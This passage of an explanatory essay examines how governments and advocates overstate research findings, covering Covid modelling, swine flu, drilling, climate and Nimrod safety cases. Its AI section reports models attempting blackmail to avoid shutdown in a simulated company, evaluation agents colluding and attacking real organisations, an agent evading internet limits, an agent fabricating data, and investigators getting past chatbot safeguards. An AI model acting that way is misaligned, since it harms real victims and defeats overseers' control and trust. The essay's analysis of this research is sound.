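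On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation, which monitors the use of official statistics in Britain, criticised the lack of published information. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, the regulator objected that Johnson had referred to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a model officials used for operational planning, when nobody had published its data or assumptions. The sources for the slides had appeared three days late. Osborne (2020), in *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*, linked this criticism to the figure of 4,000.

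A planning scenario helps a government prepare by estimating, for example, how many hospital beds the country might need if things went badly. It can be a good reason to act, but people can judge it only if they know how pessimistic its assumptions are. Ed Humpherson, who ran the regulator, wrote to Vallance that when governments refer to a model in public, they should publish its outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time (Humpherson, 2020). He did not question the lockdown itself or accuse anyone of trying to mislead.

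In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) agreed with the principle. He replied that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, had published more than 400 items, and that delays sometimes arose because his office did not own the data. His letter did not discuss the scenario, although he had already expressed regret if the handling of the figures had caused public concern.

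Johnson had at first resisted a lockdown, so he had not simply found evidence for one he already wanted. In September he rejected SAGE's advice to impose a short early lockdown, known as a circuit breaker, as East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) recounts from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* criticises that missed chance and the weakness of the restrictions that autumn. When Johnson changed his mind, the public saw a more extreme number than he needed.

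Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, is mostly positive about the scientists in its report on political decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). She writes that they worked under extraordinary pressure, often unpaid, and that people may fairly disagree with their advice but not threaten them. She also quotes Johnson's praise of Vallance and Whitty for presenting the science in a way that was useful to politicians. That praise was for what they told ministers in private, and a slide that works for a minister who can ask questions may not work for a television audience. In *Core UK decision making and political governance Wales Module 2B*, the inquiry recommends that in future emergencies governments routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups at the earliest opportunity, unless they have good reason not to.

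### Does misuse matter if the policy was defensible?

Three of these policies were defensible. SAGE had wanted tighter restrictions for weeks before the lockdown. Stopping deep-water drilling was reasonable while nobody had managed to close a well that was pouring oil into the Gulf. Ordering swine flu vaccine also made sense. Suppose a pandemic of moderate severity would have killed 30,000 Americans. At the odds that most committee members recalled, the expected toll was between 600 and 6,000 deaths. If the vaccine had prevented all of them, the $135 million Ford requested from Congress would have come to between $22,500 and $225,000 per death prevented.

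Iraq differs from these cases because Bush's public argument for war rested largely on weapons that did not exist. The omitted caveats could have been among the few signs to the public of how weak that argument was.

Politicians can sometimes win support for drastic action without exaggerating the threat. Ford told the country that no one knew how serious the threat was, and Congress still gave him all the money he asked for within about three weeks. Johnson could have made an honest case by pointing out that deaths had already reached the level Whitty had warned of. A politician might reply that people won't accept hard measures on a maybe, which is a serious concern because a lockdown works only if most people obey it. Nobody can know whether a calmer press conference would have persuaded fewer people to stay at home.

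Misuse can also make a defensible policy worse. If Mathews had written to the budget director that experts put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, the obvious next question would have been the one Alexander asked, which was how to tell whether it was coming. The answer might have been to make the vaccine, watch for outbreaks over the summer and vaccinate people only if the virus spread. An official who believes that an epidemic "will" come has little reason to plan for its absence. One extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people would have been a small harm compared with a pandemic, but no pandemic came, so the vaccine made those people ill without any benefit to offset the harm.

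In the Gulf, the engineers supported a narrower version of the policy, but the edited summary suggested that they had endorsed the broad one, so the public could not see that there was a choice to debate. The summary also gave opponents of the moratorium an argument against it. Companies that supply and service offshore rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the moratorium, mainly because the department had not justified such a sweeping ban. He also called the statement about peer review misleading. The department could have made its own case in May without claiming the engineers' support. It did so in July, when it issued a new suspension and explained its reasons more fully, including that companies were not yet ready to contain another deep-water blowout.

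The damage to public trust is harder to establish. Humpherson warned that poor transparency could undermine confidence in statistics, but he did not measure whether it had. Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors, journalists and politicians overwhelmingly remembered the swine flu programme as a fiasco or worse. They thought its effect on the general public was probably small and possibly positive, since the publicity may have introduced many people to flu vaccination. However, they cautioned that there was no reliable evidence either way.

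## Have findings on AI risk been used in this way?

A wiretapped call exposed Guido Bertolaso's plans for the L'Aquila meeting, and emails revealed who moved the sentence about peer review in the drilling report. No comparable record has surfaced about AI. But in public arguments, people have stated hedged AI findings more firmly than the researchers had. Three of these arguments are well documented. They were about whether freely downloadable models would help bioterrorists (2023), an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive (2025), and a test of popular chatbots by the US Congress's auditors (2026).

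### Footnotes on bioterrorism, 2023

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. Its developer can't take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way, partly because of the risk of biological weapons.

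The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk that they could find in the paper. The audit, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), concludes that none of the cited work was good evidence for restricting open models. It proposes that such evidence should show both that a model supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. Nuclear weapons fail the second requirement because a bomb maker's main problem is getting refined uranium, which a physics textbook doesn't help with.

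The experiment that policy papers cited most often did not meet even the first requirement. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic and got relevant answers, but no second group tried to find the same information with a search engine. Suppose 6 in 10 students succeed with a chatbot. If 6 in 10 would also have succeeded with a search engine, the chatbot adds nothing, but if only 2 in 10 would have, it triples the success rate. The experiment cannot show which is true. A follow-up study, which gave people with some training in biology two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, also lacked this comparison, but the later trial by Hong and colleagues included it.

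Other citations lost their hedges on the way into the policy paper, according to *Propaganda or Science*:

- A review of how AI might contribute to biological misuse called it an "open question" how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching dangerous topics. The policy paper cited the review for the claim that capable models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain.
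- The policy paper cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that models could reduce the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens. The passage that 1a3orn found concerned compounds that were already publicly available online.
- Anthropic wrote that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today" and growing. The policy paper reported this in one place as "significant potential for biosecurity risk", though in another it did mention that the effect was small at the time.

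Anthropic's statement was the best of this evidence. It came from more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts and made the right comparison. But Anthropic did not publish the data, so readers had to trust its judgement.

A separate overview by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, went further than the policy paper. It cited the student experiment to support the claim that AIs "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". The experiment had no comparison group, so it does not justify the word "will".

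One of the follow-up study's authors replied publicly to the audit. They agreed that a group using only Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered including one but decided against it. They also accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its main point that future models would increase it significantly.

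The policy paper's defenders similarly distinguished between current and future models. They pointed to a footnote that said "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and made no predictions about the next generation. The paper recommended that developers assess each model and keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits. The audit also overstated, then, when it described the paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. 1a3orn accepted that they should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models, but objected that the paper discussed the dangers of models far in the future while recommending policies to start soon.

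This disclaimer is a fair response to the charge that the paper exaggerated the danger of existing models, but it does not justify the citations, because a study that could not measure the uplift from a 2023 model is also a poor basis for predicting the uplift from a later one. Several commenters made a better argument for worrying about future models, which did not rely on these experiments. They said biology is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts, so a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably help make a weapon too. Others replied that paper and electric lighting also help weapon makers, and that the question is whether AI helps them more than it helps everyone else, but neither side had data on this.

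### Did the funder want a particular answer?

In the audit, 1a3orn also made a more serious accusation, about funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, had funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for AI Safety, and many of the researchers they cited. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know the answer but funded experiments that couldn't provide it. Or it might have wanted studies just good enough to cite in papers whose conclusion was already fixed, and got them. The second would be policy-based evidence making, though by a private foundation. 1a3orn thought the truth could be somewhere in between.

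A list of grants cannot show whether Open Philanthropy paid for a particular answer, because a foundation worried about biological risk will fund people who study it, whatever it hopes they find. An employee of another organisation it funded wrote that in a year and a half they had hardly ever known it to ask for specific work. The foundation had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued that developing a biological weapon is a much greater obstacle than learning how, and 1a3orn cited that research in the audit. This counts somewhat against the idea that the foundation paid for one answer, but like the list of grants, it is only circumstantial.

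In the audit, 1a3orn also argues that nothing in the chain of studies, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, could have shown that open models were safe. It is worth asking whether any commissioned research could have produced a reassuring result, but 1a3orn's answer is too strong. The chatbots might have given the students useless advice, which would have been reassuring about those models even without a comparison group. If the advice was useful, however, the experiments couldn't show whether the students could have found the same information on the internet.

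Secrecy makes the question harder to answer. Some biosecurity researchers believe they have evidence that is too dangerous to publish, and an employee of SecureBio, the organisation behind the follow-up study, suggested that outsiders should allow for this. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret information need to be especially careful with the evidence they do show, and should pay informed critics to examine it. Both points are reasonable. If a policy rests partly on hidden evidence, an outsider who finds only weak citations can't tell whether its supporters really have anything stronger.

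Two of the four tests concern a decision-maker's policy, but here researchers were making a proposal that no government had adopted. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI asked officials to study the costs and benefits of open models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. American officials therefore had a convenient excuse to ban open models and did not use it. The paper does fail the test about claiming more than the studies showed, but 1a3orn did not establish that it left out contrary evidence.

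The audit describes the evidence in 2023, when the best open models were much weaker. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting in its system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own model, and it concerns well-resourced groups, so it doesn't contradict the Hong trial's result for novices or show that the citations of 2023 were justified.

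American policy on open models has not followed the warnings. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the White House began developing a voluntary scheme in June 2026 to test advanced models before release, but officials told companies it would not cover open-weight models.

### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues. They used simulations to test whether AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails, would harm the organisation that used them in order to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. They tested 16 models from several developers.

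In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for an invented company. It reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody tells the model to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still each attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

Like the imaginary dam's 3%, the 96% is conditional on the model, company and emails in the test. The study did not estimate how often real deployments resemble this scenario, and they may hardly ever do.

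Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options other than failing at their goal or doing harm, whereas a real employee could usually complain to a colleague or ask for more time. They also acknowledged that they had placed the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. They reported that they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

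The researchers also checked whether the models might have been playing along with a test. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of those where it said it was being tested. This makes it less likely that the models were playing along, though what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

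### One study, two opposite uses

Fox Business' April 2026 article *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* covers both an alarmed and a dismissive reading of the study. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said of the models that "every single one of them went outside of their credentials and permissions" and that they burrowed into systems they had no authority to enter. But in the blackmail scenario, the researchers had given the models access to the emails, so the models did not need to break in. Atkins also describes the behavior as universal, although its rate varied by model. In the remarks Fox Business quotes, she does not mention that the company was imaginary.

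David Sacks, who co-chairs President Donald Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the study irresponsible. He said its authors had revised their prompt over 200 times to produce a headline, and that in the scenario "blackmail was really the only logical result". He also said the model was following instructions, not scheming.

The first of these is a serious criticism. If researchers try many scenarios and publish the one with the most blackmail, the rate in that scenario is very weak evidence of how often blackmail happens in general. If 199 versions produced none and one produced it 96% of the time, the average over all 200 would be about 0.5%. But engineers also look for failures by changing the conditions until something breaks, and a bridge that collapses only under one unusual load still has a weakness. The study's claim was that models from several developers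 can resort to blackmail without anyone asking them to, and repeatedly revising the scenario does not undermine that claim.

His other two criticisms go too far. DeepSeek-R1 refrained from blackmail in 21 of 100 runs, so blackmail was not the only possible result. The researchers did give the models goals and deliberately made the situation tempting, but they were studying whether a model would choose a harmful way to pursue a goal, which is different from obeying an order to do harm.

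Sacks then added, "we actually have not seen any examples of this behavior in the wild". He was partly repeating a caveat from Lynch and colleagues, who had reported no real cases in June 2025. The caveat was accurate then, but Sacks was speaking ten months later.

### What had happened outside the laboratory?

Whether Sacks was right in April depends on what he meant by "this behavior". If he meant an AI agent blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown, none of the incidents below is an example. If he meant deception or disobedience in general, a study published in March by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already collected many examples. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the study gathered nearly 700 incidents from users' posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and invented data to support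 the claim.

These reports are weak evidence of how often AI systems deceive people, because users choose what to post and some may have mistaken an ordinary error for deceit. The study found almost five times as many incidents at the end of the period as at the start, but part of that rise could be due to more people using agents. Most incidents also had low stakes. The reports are enough to show that "no examples" is wrong on the broad reading, but they don't help assess the risk of blackmail.

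Much more serious incidents followed. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

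On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Some of those evaluations dated back to April, the month of Sacks's interview, but the public did not yet know about them. In September, OpenAI reported another incident, in which an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. PYMNTS notes that nobody directed an attack in the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

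None of these incidents involved blackmail, and the agents were not trying to avoid replacement. In July they were taking part in hacking tests, so it is not surprising that they attempted hacking. The incidents began in evaluations, not in ordinary use, but the victims were real and nobody had told the agents to attack them. In both the study and the incidents, an AI agent with a goal did something harmful that no one had requested. Anyone who now repeats Sacks's sentence as a general assurance that AI agents do not do this outside simulations is relying on an outdated claim.

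Sacks's remarks are closer than Atkins's to a government's use of evidence. He was Trump's adviser on AI when the study appeared, and the administration had already committed itself to light regulation. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, five months before the study, which evidently did not change the policy. But Sacks was rejecting a finding that critics of the policy could use. He did not say that the study had led the administration to its policy or proved AI safe. Governments are entitled to dispute a study, and much in this one was open to dispute. Sacks can fairly be criticised for overstating his case and, if he knew of the March study, for not mentioning it.

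### Congress's auditors test four chatbots

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress and usually audits government departments, tested four chatbots without telling the companies that make them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released publicly on 18 November, names the four as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb and two to a scenario about damaging the electricity grid.

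Each chatbot at first refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. Investigators took less than 12 hours per chatbot to get around the safeguards and obtain information that could help an attacker. They then checked what they safely could by consulting experts and visiting sites, and judged the plans largely viable despite some errors, such as misplaced roads. GAO does not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

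The tests show that a determined person could defeat the safeguards of four leading products as they stood that spring, but not how often one would succeed. If the chance of success were 50%, four successes in four tests would still happen one time in 16. If the four tests are treated as alike, an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 40% to 100%.

MeriTalk (2026), a publication on government technology, reports that GAO accepted three limitations that Anthropic raised: the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between chatbots. Investigators had also combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.

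Anthropic also raised an objection that returns to the 2023 argument. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the company said GAO had not measured uplift, because it had not established what someone could do without a chatbot. MeriTalk does not list this among the limits GAO accepted. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO did acknowledge that the details "were not novel" and that many were available online. But it added that the chatbots took hours to finish plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months.

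If that is right, the chatbots provided considerable uplift, since saving an attacker weeks matters even when every fact is public. But no second group of investigators did the same job with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is only an estimate. Anthropic has an obvious interest in raising this objection, but 1a3orn had already made the same one against researchers who wanted stricter rules, and one of those researchers had accepted it.

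The companies could also quote the tests selectively. FedScoop reports that Kevin Walsh, a GAO official, described in a GAO video interview a discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. The company's representatives counted about a third of the replies as harmless, a third as refusals, and others as attempts to steer the user towards something safer. A press officer could truthfully report that the chatbot had handled most prompts well. Walsh answered that investigators had still got what they were after, and for this kind of test he is right, because an attacker needs only one success.

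OpenAI said that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind three responses that OpenAI considered unacceptable. That is a reason not to apply the spring results to later products without new tests. But the refusals don't show that the new model is secure, because an investigator can try another approach.

### "When, not if"

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the report. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. On the day of publication she said that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. She said the report showed that the threat was "no longer theoretical", and that unless Congress acted, a major attack planned with AI was a question of "when – not if". She called on Congress to legislate quickly and planned an early hearing on AI risks.

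The 12-hour figure comes from the report, but GAO had warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators were professionals, and a terrorist working alone might take much longer or fail. Four tests of chatbots could not support a forecast as near-certain as "when, not if", because the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether the police stop them. In the statements quoted in the news coverage, Hassan did not mention that the details were already available online or that GAO had accepted limits to its tests.

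She was not the only one to state the findings more firmly. CBS News wrote in its headline that the platforms had planned an attack "when asked to", which leaves out the refusals that investigators first had to overcome. GAO itself concluded that if its staff had been malicious and carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm". Most listeners would remember the "grave harm" more than the "could". MeriTalk reports that GAO also said the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond what the chatbots supplied.

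Hassan wanted action on AI well before GAO began its tests. *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security* (2025), from Senator Hassan's office, announces a bill she introduced with the Republican Jim Banks. The bill would spend $10 million over five years on two research competitions, one on making AI decisions easier to understand and one on making AI systems harder to manipulate, but it would not require companies to test anything.

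According to the same announcement, Senator Hassan helped introduce a bill in 2024 against extreme risks from AI, such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The description matches the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which she sponsored with Mitt Romney and three other senators. It would have created a federal office to review the most powerful models before release. In a later letter published by her office, Hassan and the Republican Joni Ernst asked for a robust federal response to cyberattacks run largely by AI. They described attacks that had already succeeded against several organisations and requested answers by 9 January 2026.

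By her own account, the threat was already more than theoretical before GAO started testing. She had evidently made up her mind before the report, although her November statement suggests that the report settled the matter. If the chatbots had refused every request, she could still have pointed to the real cyberattacks, and it is hard to imagine her dropping the subject. This looks like political use in Carol Weiss's sense, with the report used to support a position she already held.

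It would be unfair to claim much more than this. Hassan's earlier bills are public and some had Republican co-sponsors, so she was not hiding that they came before GAO's findings. In 2024 she thought AI created serious risks and needed federal attention, a view compatible with many different laws. According to FedScoop, she is now considering requiring more rigorous safety testing. GAO's findings may well have influenced that choice, since GAO had just shown that the companies' own safeguards were not enough. GAO made no recommendations, and in her quoted statements she does not claim that it endorsed a bill.

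The wording of her request also matters. GAO describes its task as showing how people can use commercial AI for malicious purposes and how this increases the risks. Asking how something can happen will usually produce an example of it happening. The chatbots might have refused, so the result was not guaranteed, but she did not ask how much AI adds to what a search engine already provides or how many attacks a new law would prevent. Justin Parkhurst would probably call this "issue bias". It makes the report good evidence about safeguards but weak evidence about how much more likely an attack has become.

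### Overstatement is easier to show than a prior decision

The table applies the four tests to each use of a finding, including both uses of the blackmail study.

| Who used the finding | Had they settled on a policy first? | Would they have kept it after the opposite finding? | Did they claim more than the study showed? | Did they leave out contrary evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023 | Not shown; it was making a proposal | Unknown | Yes, in several citations | Not shown |
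| Atkins, April 2026 | She named no policy | Does not apply | Yes | She left out the simulation, in the remarks quoted |
| Sacks, April 2026 | Yes, light regulation | Almost certainly | Yes, in parts | Yes, the March study, if he knew of it |
| Hassan, November 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Probably | Yes | She left out the report's limits, in the remarks quoted |

There is strong evidence that people overstate AI findings in public debate. Anyone can compare the quotations with the studies, and people exaggerate in both directions. The evidence is weak, however, that a government has used an AI finding to present an earlier decision as the result of research. Hassan's case is the closest, but she is one legislator, and her bills have not become law. Sacks defended a policy that was in force, but he was arguing against a finding and did not claim that his policy was based on one.

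Misuse could be more common than it looks, for two reasons. First, relevant documents can take years to appear. The recording of Bertolaso became public almost three years after the L'Aquila earthquake, and the British inquiry into BSE reported more than ten years after ministers first reassured the public about beef. Comparable records about AI from 2025 and 2026 may not be available yet. Second, these disputes are visible because independent people produced the findings or could check them. When a government tests a model itself, as the United States has done with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, outsiders may have much less to compare its announcement with.

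Hassan's case is the easiest to follow up. If her committee produces a bill in 2027, readers can compare its provisions with those she supported in 2024, before GAO had tested anything. A bill that repeated the old provisions and cited the new report as their origin would be much better evidence of misuse than any of her statements so far. If the bill instead addressed the weaknesses GAO found, that would suggest the report had changed her mind about what to do.

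## What changes when the decision-maker controls the risk assessment?

Sometimes the government or company that makes a decision also produces the finding used to justify it. Misuse is then much harder to detect than selective citation.

If the water minister quotes only the survey that put the dam's yearly risk at 3%, a journalist can find the one that put it at 0.5%. Suppose instead that neither survey exists yet and she commissions one. She can pick engineers who have warned about old dams for years. She can ask them whether the dam might fail but not whether a cheap repair would make it safe. She can release their report on the morning she announces the draining, before other engineers have time to read it, and write the press summary herself. Nobody has to lie, and the journalist may find no contrary survey because nobody has done one.

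Holding back results has a similar effect. Suppose the true yearly risk is 3% and the ministry commissions five unbiased surveys, whose estimates vary around 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the five will average about 4.2%. If the ministry publishes only that one, the public sees an estimate about 40% too high, and a reviewer who checked the engineers' work line by line might find no errors.

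A decision-maker can control a risk assessment without misusing it. Somebody has to choose who writes an official report, and ministries and companies often hold data that outsiders lack. The British government chose Southwood and his colleagues, and they still warned it how serious a mistake about BSE could be. So it matters whether the authors could have reached an unwelcome answer, and whether the public would have seen it if they had.

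### Five authors and a repeal

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for American limits on climate pollution. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of whether it should stand, and on 12 March the EPA announced that it would reconsider the finding.

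The Energy Department began its scientific assessment after that. According to the preface, Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled the authors in late March and gave them until the end of May to produce a draft. All five, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, had publicly disputed parts of the mainstream view of climate change. The same spring, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular review of climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

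On 29 July the department published the five authors' report, and the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. The report accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet but claimed that the effects were probably less severe than many scientists believe, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). The EPA's main argument was about what the Clean Air Act allows it to regulate, but it also made a scientific argument that relied heavily on the group's work.

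Some scientists cited in the report said that it had misrepresented their work. Zeke Hausfather's 2019 study examined how well old climate models had predicted warming. It found that 14 of 17 projections were consistent with what happened, after adjusting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. Hausfather complained that the report ignored this result and used a single chart from the study's supplementary material to cast doubt on models. Ben Santer, who studies how to distinguish human from natural causes of warming, said that the report cited his research on the cooling of the upper atmosphere to support a conclusion that contradicted it.

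In September more than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, in which they said the report cherry-picked evidence and was unfit to inform policy. The National Academies separately reviewed the evidence that month and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

In their defence, the authors wrote in the preface that they had accepted the work on condition that nobody in government would edit it, and that the department had kept to that condition. They also said they had not had time to cover every topic and that their brief included evidence that challenged the consensus. The department invited public comments and presented the report as the start of a debate.

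A review written by dissenters can be useful, because specialists who agree with each other may stop checking their shared assumptions. But if Wright already knew the views of all five people he chose, he did not need to edit their text. He also claimed more for the report than they did. They said that their review was incomplete and that they had been asked to include dissent, while Wright wrote in his foreword that it faithfully represented the state of climate science.

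The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how the department had set up Wright's climate working group. The 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act requires government advisory committees to have balanced membership and hold public meetings. Wright's group had met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The department disbanded the group in September 2025, and the government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that Judge William Young then gave the department two weeks to hand over the group's records.

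On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the law had applied to the group. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he had seen "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken it, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In his view, the government had already repaired the harm by disclosing the records. He ruled on how the department had set up and run the group, not on whether the report's science was wrong.

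The released records may show more about the exercise's purpose. Environmental Defense Fund's *Records of the Trump administration's Climate Working Group* describes them as evidence that political appointees at the Energy Department arranged secret coordination between the authors and the EPA to attack the endangerment finding. The fund was suing the government, so its reading needs checking against the documents. But that reading is compatible with the ruling, since the EPA could have coordinated with the group without itself breaking the law on committees.

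When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it said it was not relying on the group's work, though it did not concede that the report was wrong. It relied on its reading of the Clean Air Act, which it said does not authorise limits on vehicle emissions to protect the global climate.

This is unusually good evidence on the second of the four tests, whether decision-makers would have kept the policy if the research had gone against it. Outsiders normally have to guess what a government would have done without a helpful finding, but here the government could no longer use the finding and went ahead with the repeal anyway. Trump had also ordered the review before anyone had assembled the authors, which suggests the same conclusion. Officials may have sincerely believed the report and dropped it only because it had become a liability in court, but the repeal evidently did not depend on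 it.

A government may repeal a rule on legal or political grounds, as Phil Willis said of the fox-hunting ban, and the final version gave the reasons for the decision more openly than the proposal did. Two departments misused science in July 2025 when they presented the work of five selected authors as a scientific case for a step the administration already wanted to take.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

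People who control an assessment can also distort it without meaning to mislead anyone, if they are already sure of the answer. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why, and he published his review in 2009.

Fuel had touched a hot pipe, probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises the review's finding that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed, and that earlier incidents should have alerted people to the danger.

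The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which was supposed to catch such problems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the ministry's own Nimrod team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case missed the fire risks from both the hot duct and the refuelling equipment.

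Haddon-Cave called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to search hard for a fatal flaw, and the safety case became paperwork to complete.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose an aircraft type has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. If the true rate were one fire per 100,000 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of a clean record, so that rate can't be ruled out at the usual 95% standard. For a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year, it would mean an average of one fire per decade. The record also covers only the conditions in which the aircraft flew. If the fire can start only during refuelling,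 and refuelling took up 5% of those hours, only 15,000 hours are relevant, and the true rate could be as high as one fire per 5,000 hours of refuelling.

In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" and faults in military safety cases, including obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, audits that checked only whether staff had followed the process, and "prior assumptions of safety". His review had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind writers to look for ways the system might kill someone, rather than try to prove it won't.

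Haddon-Cave judged that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It is hard to know how often safety cases work as intended, because there is no inquiry when an accident is prevented. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the research behind the method, discusses what kinds of study could show that they are effective. Many industries adopted safety cases before engineers had answered that question.

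### Safety cases for a company's own AI

AI researchers have borrowed the idea from these older industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies building the most advanced models should be able to explain why each one is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper takes "safe enough" to mean that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Development includes training, so a company may have to make its case before the model exists.

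A company that writes a safety case for its own model has all the choices that the water minister had. It chooses the authors, decides which dangers they consider, sets the deadline and writes the summary. It may also have spent a lot of money on the model and have a rival about to release one. If its staff find a serious problem the week before a launch, they face the same career pressure as Alex Stevens's colleagues in the civil service.

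Nobody can test an AI model before it is trained, so a company that assumes its next model is "safe anyway" has to rely on evidence from earlier or smaller ones. If its last three models did nothing dangerous, that is reasonable evidence that the next one probably won't either, provided it is much like them. But companies train new models to do things the old ones couldn't, and the old models' record can't show that those new abilities are safe, just as the Nimrod's earlier years of flying couldn't show that the refuelling equipment added later was safe.

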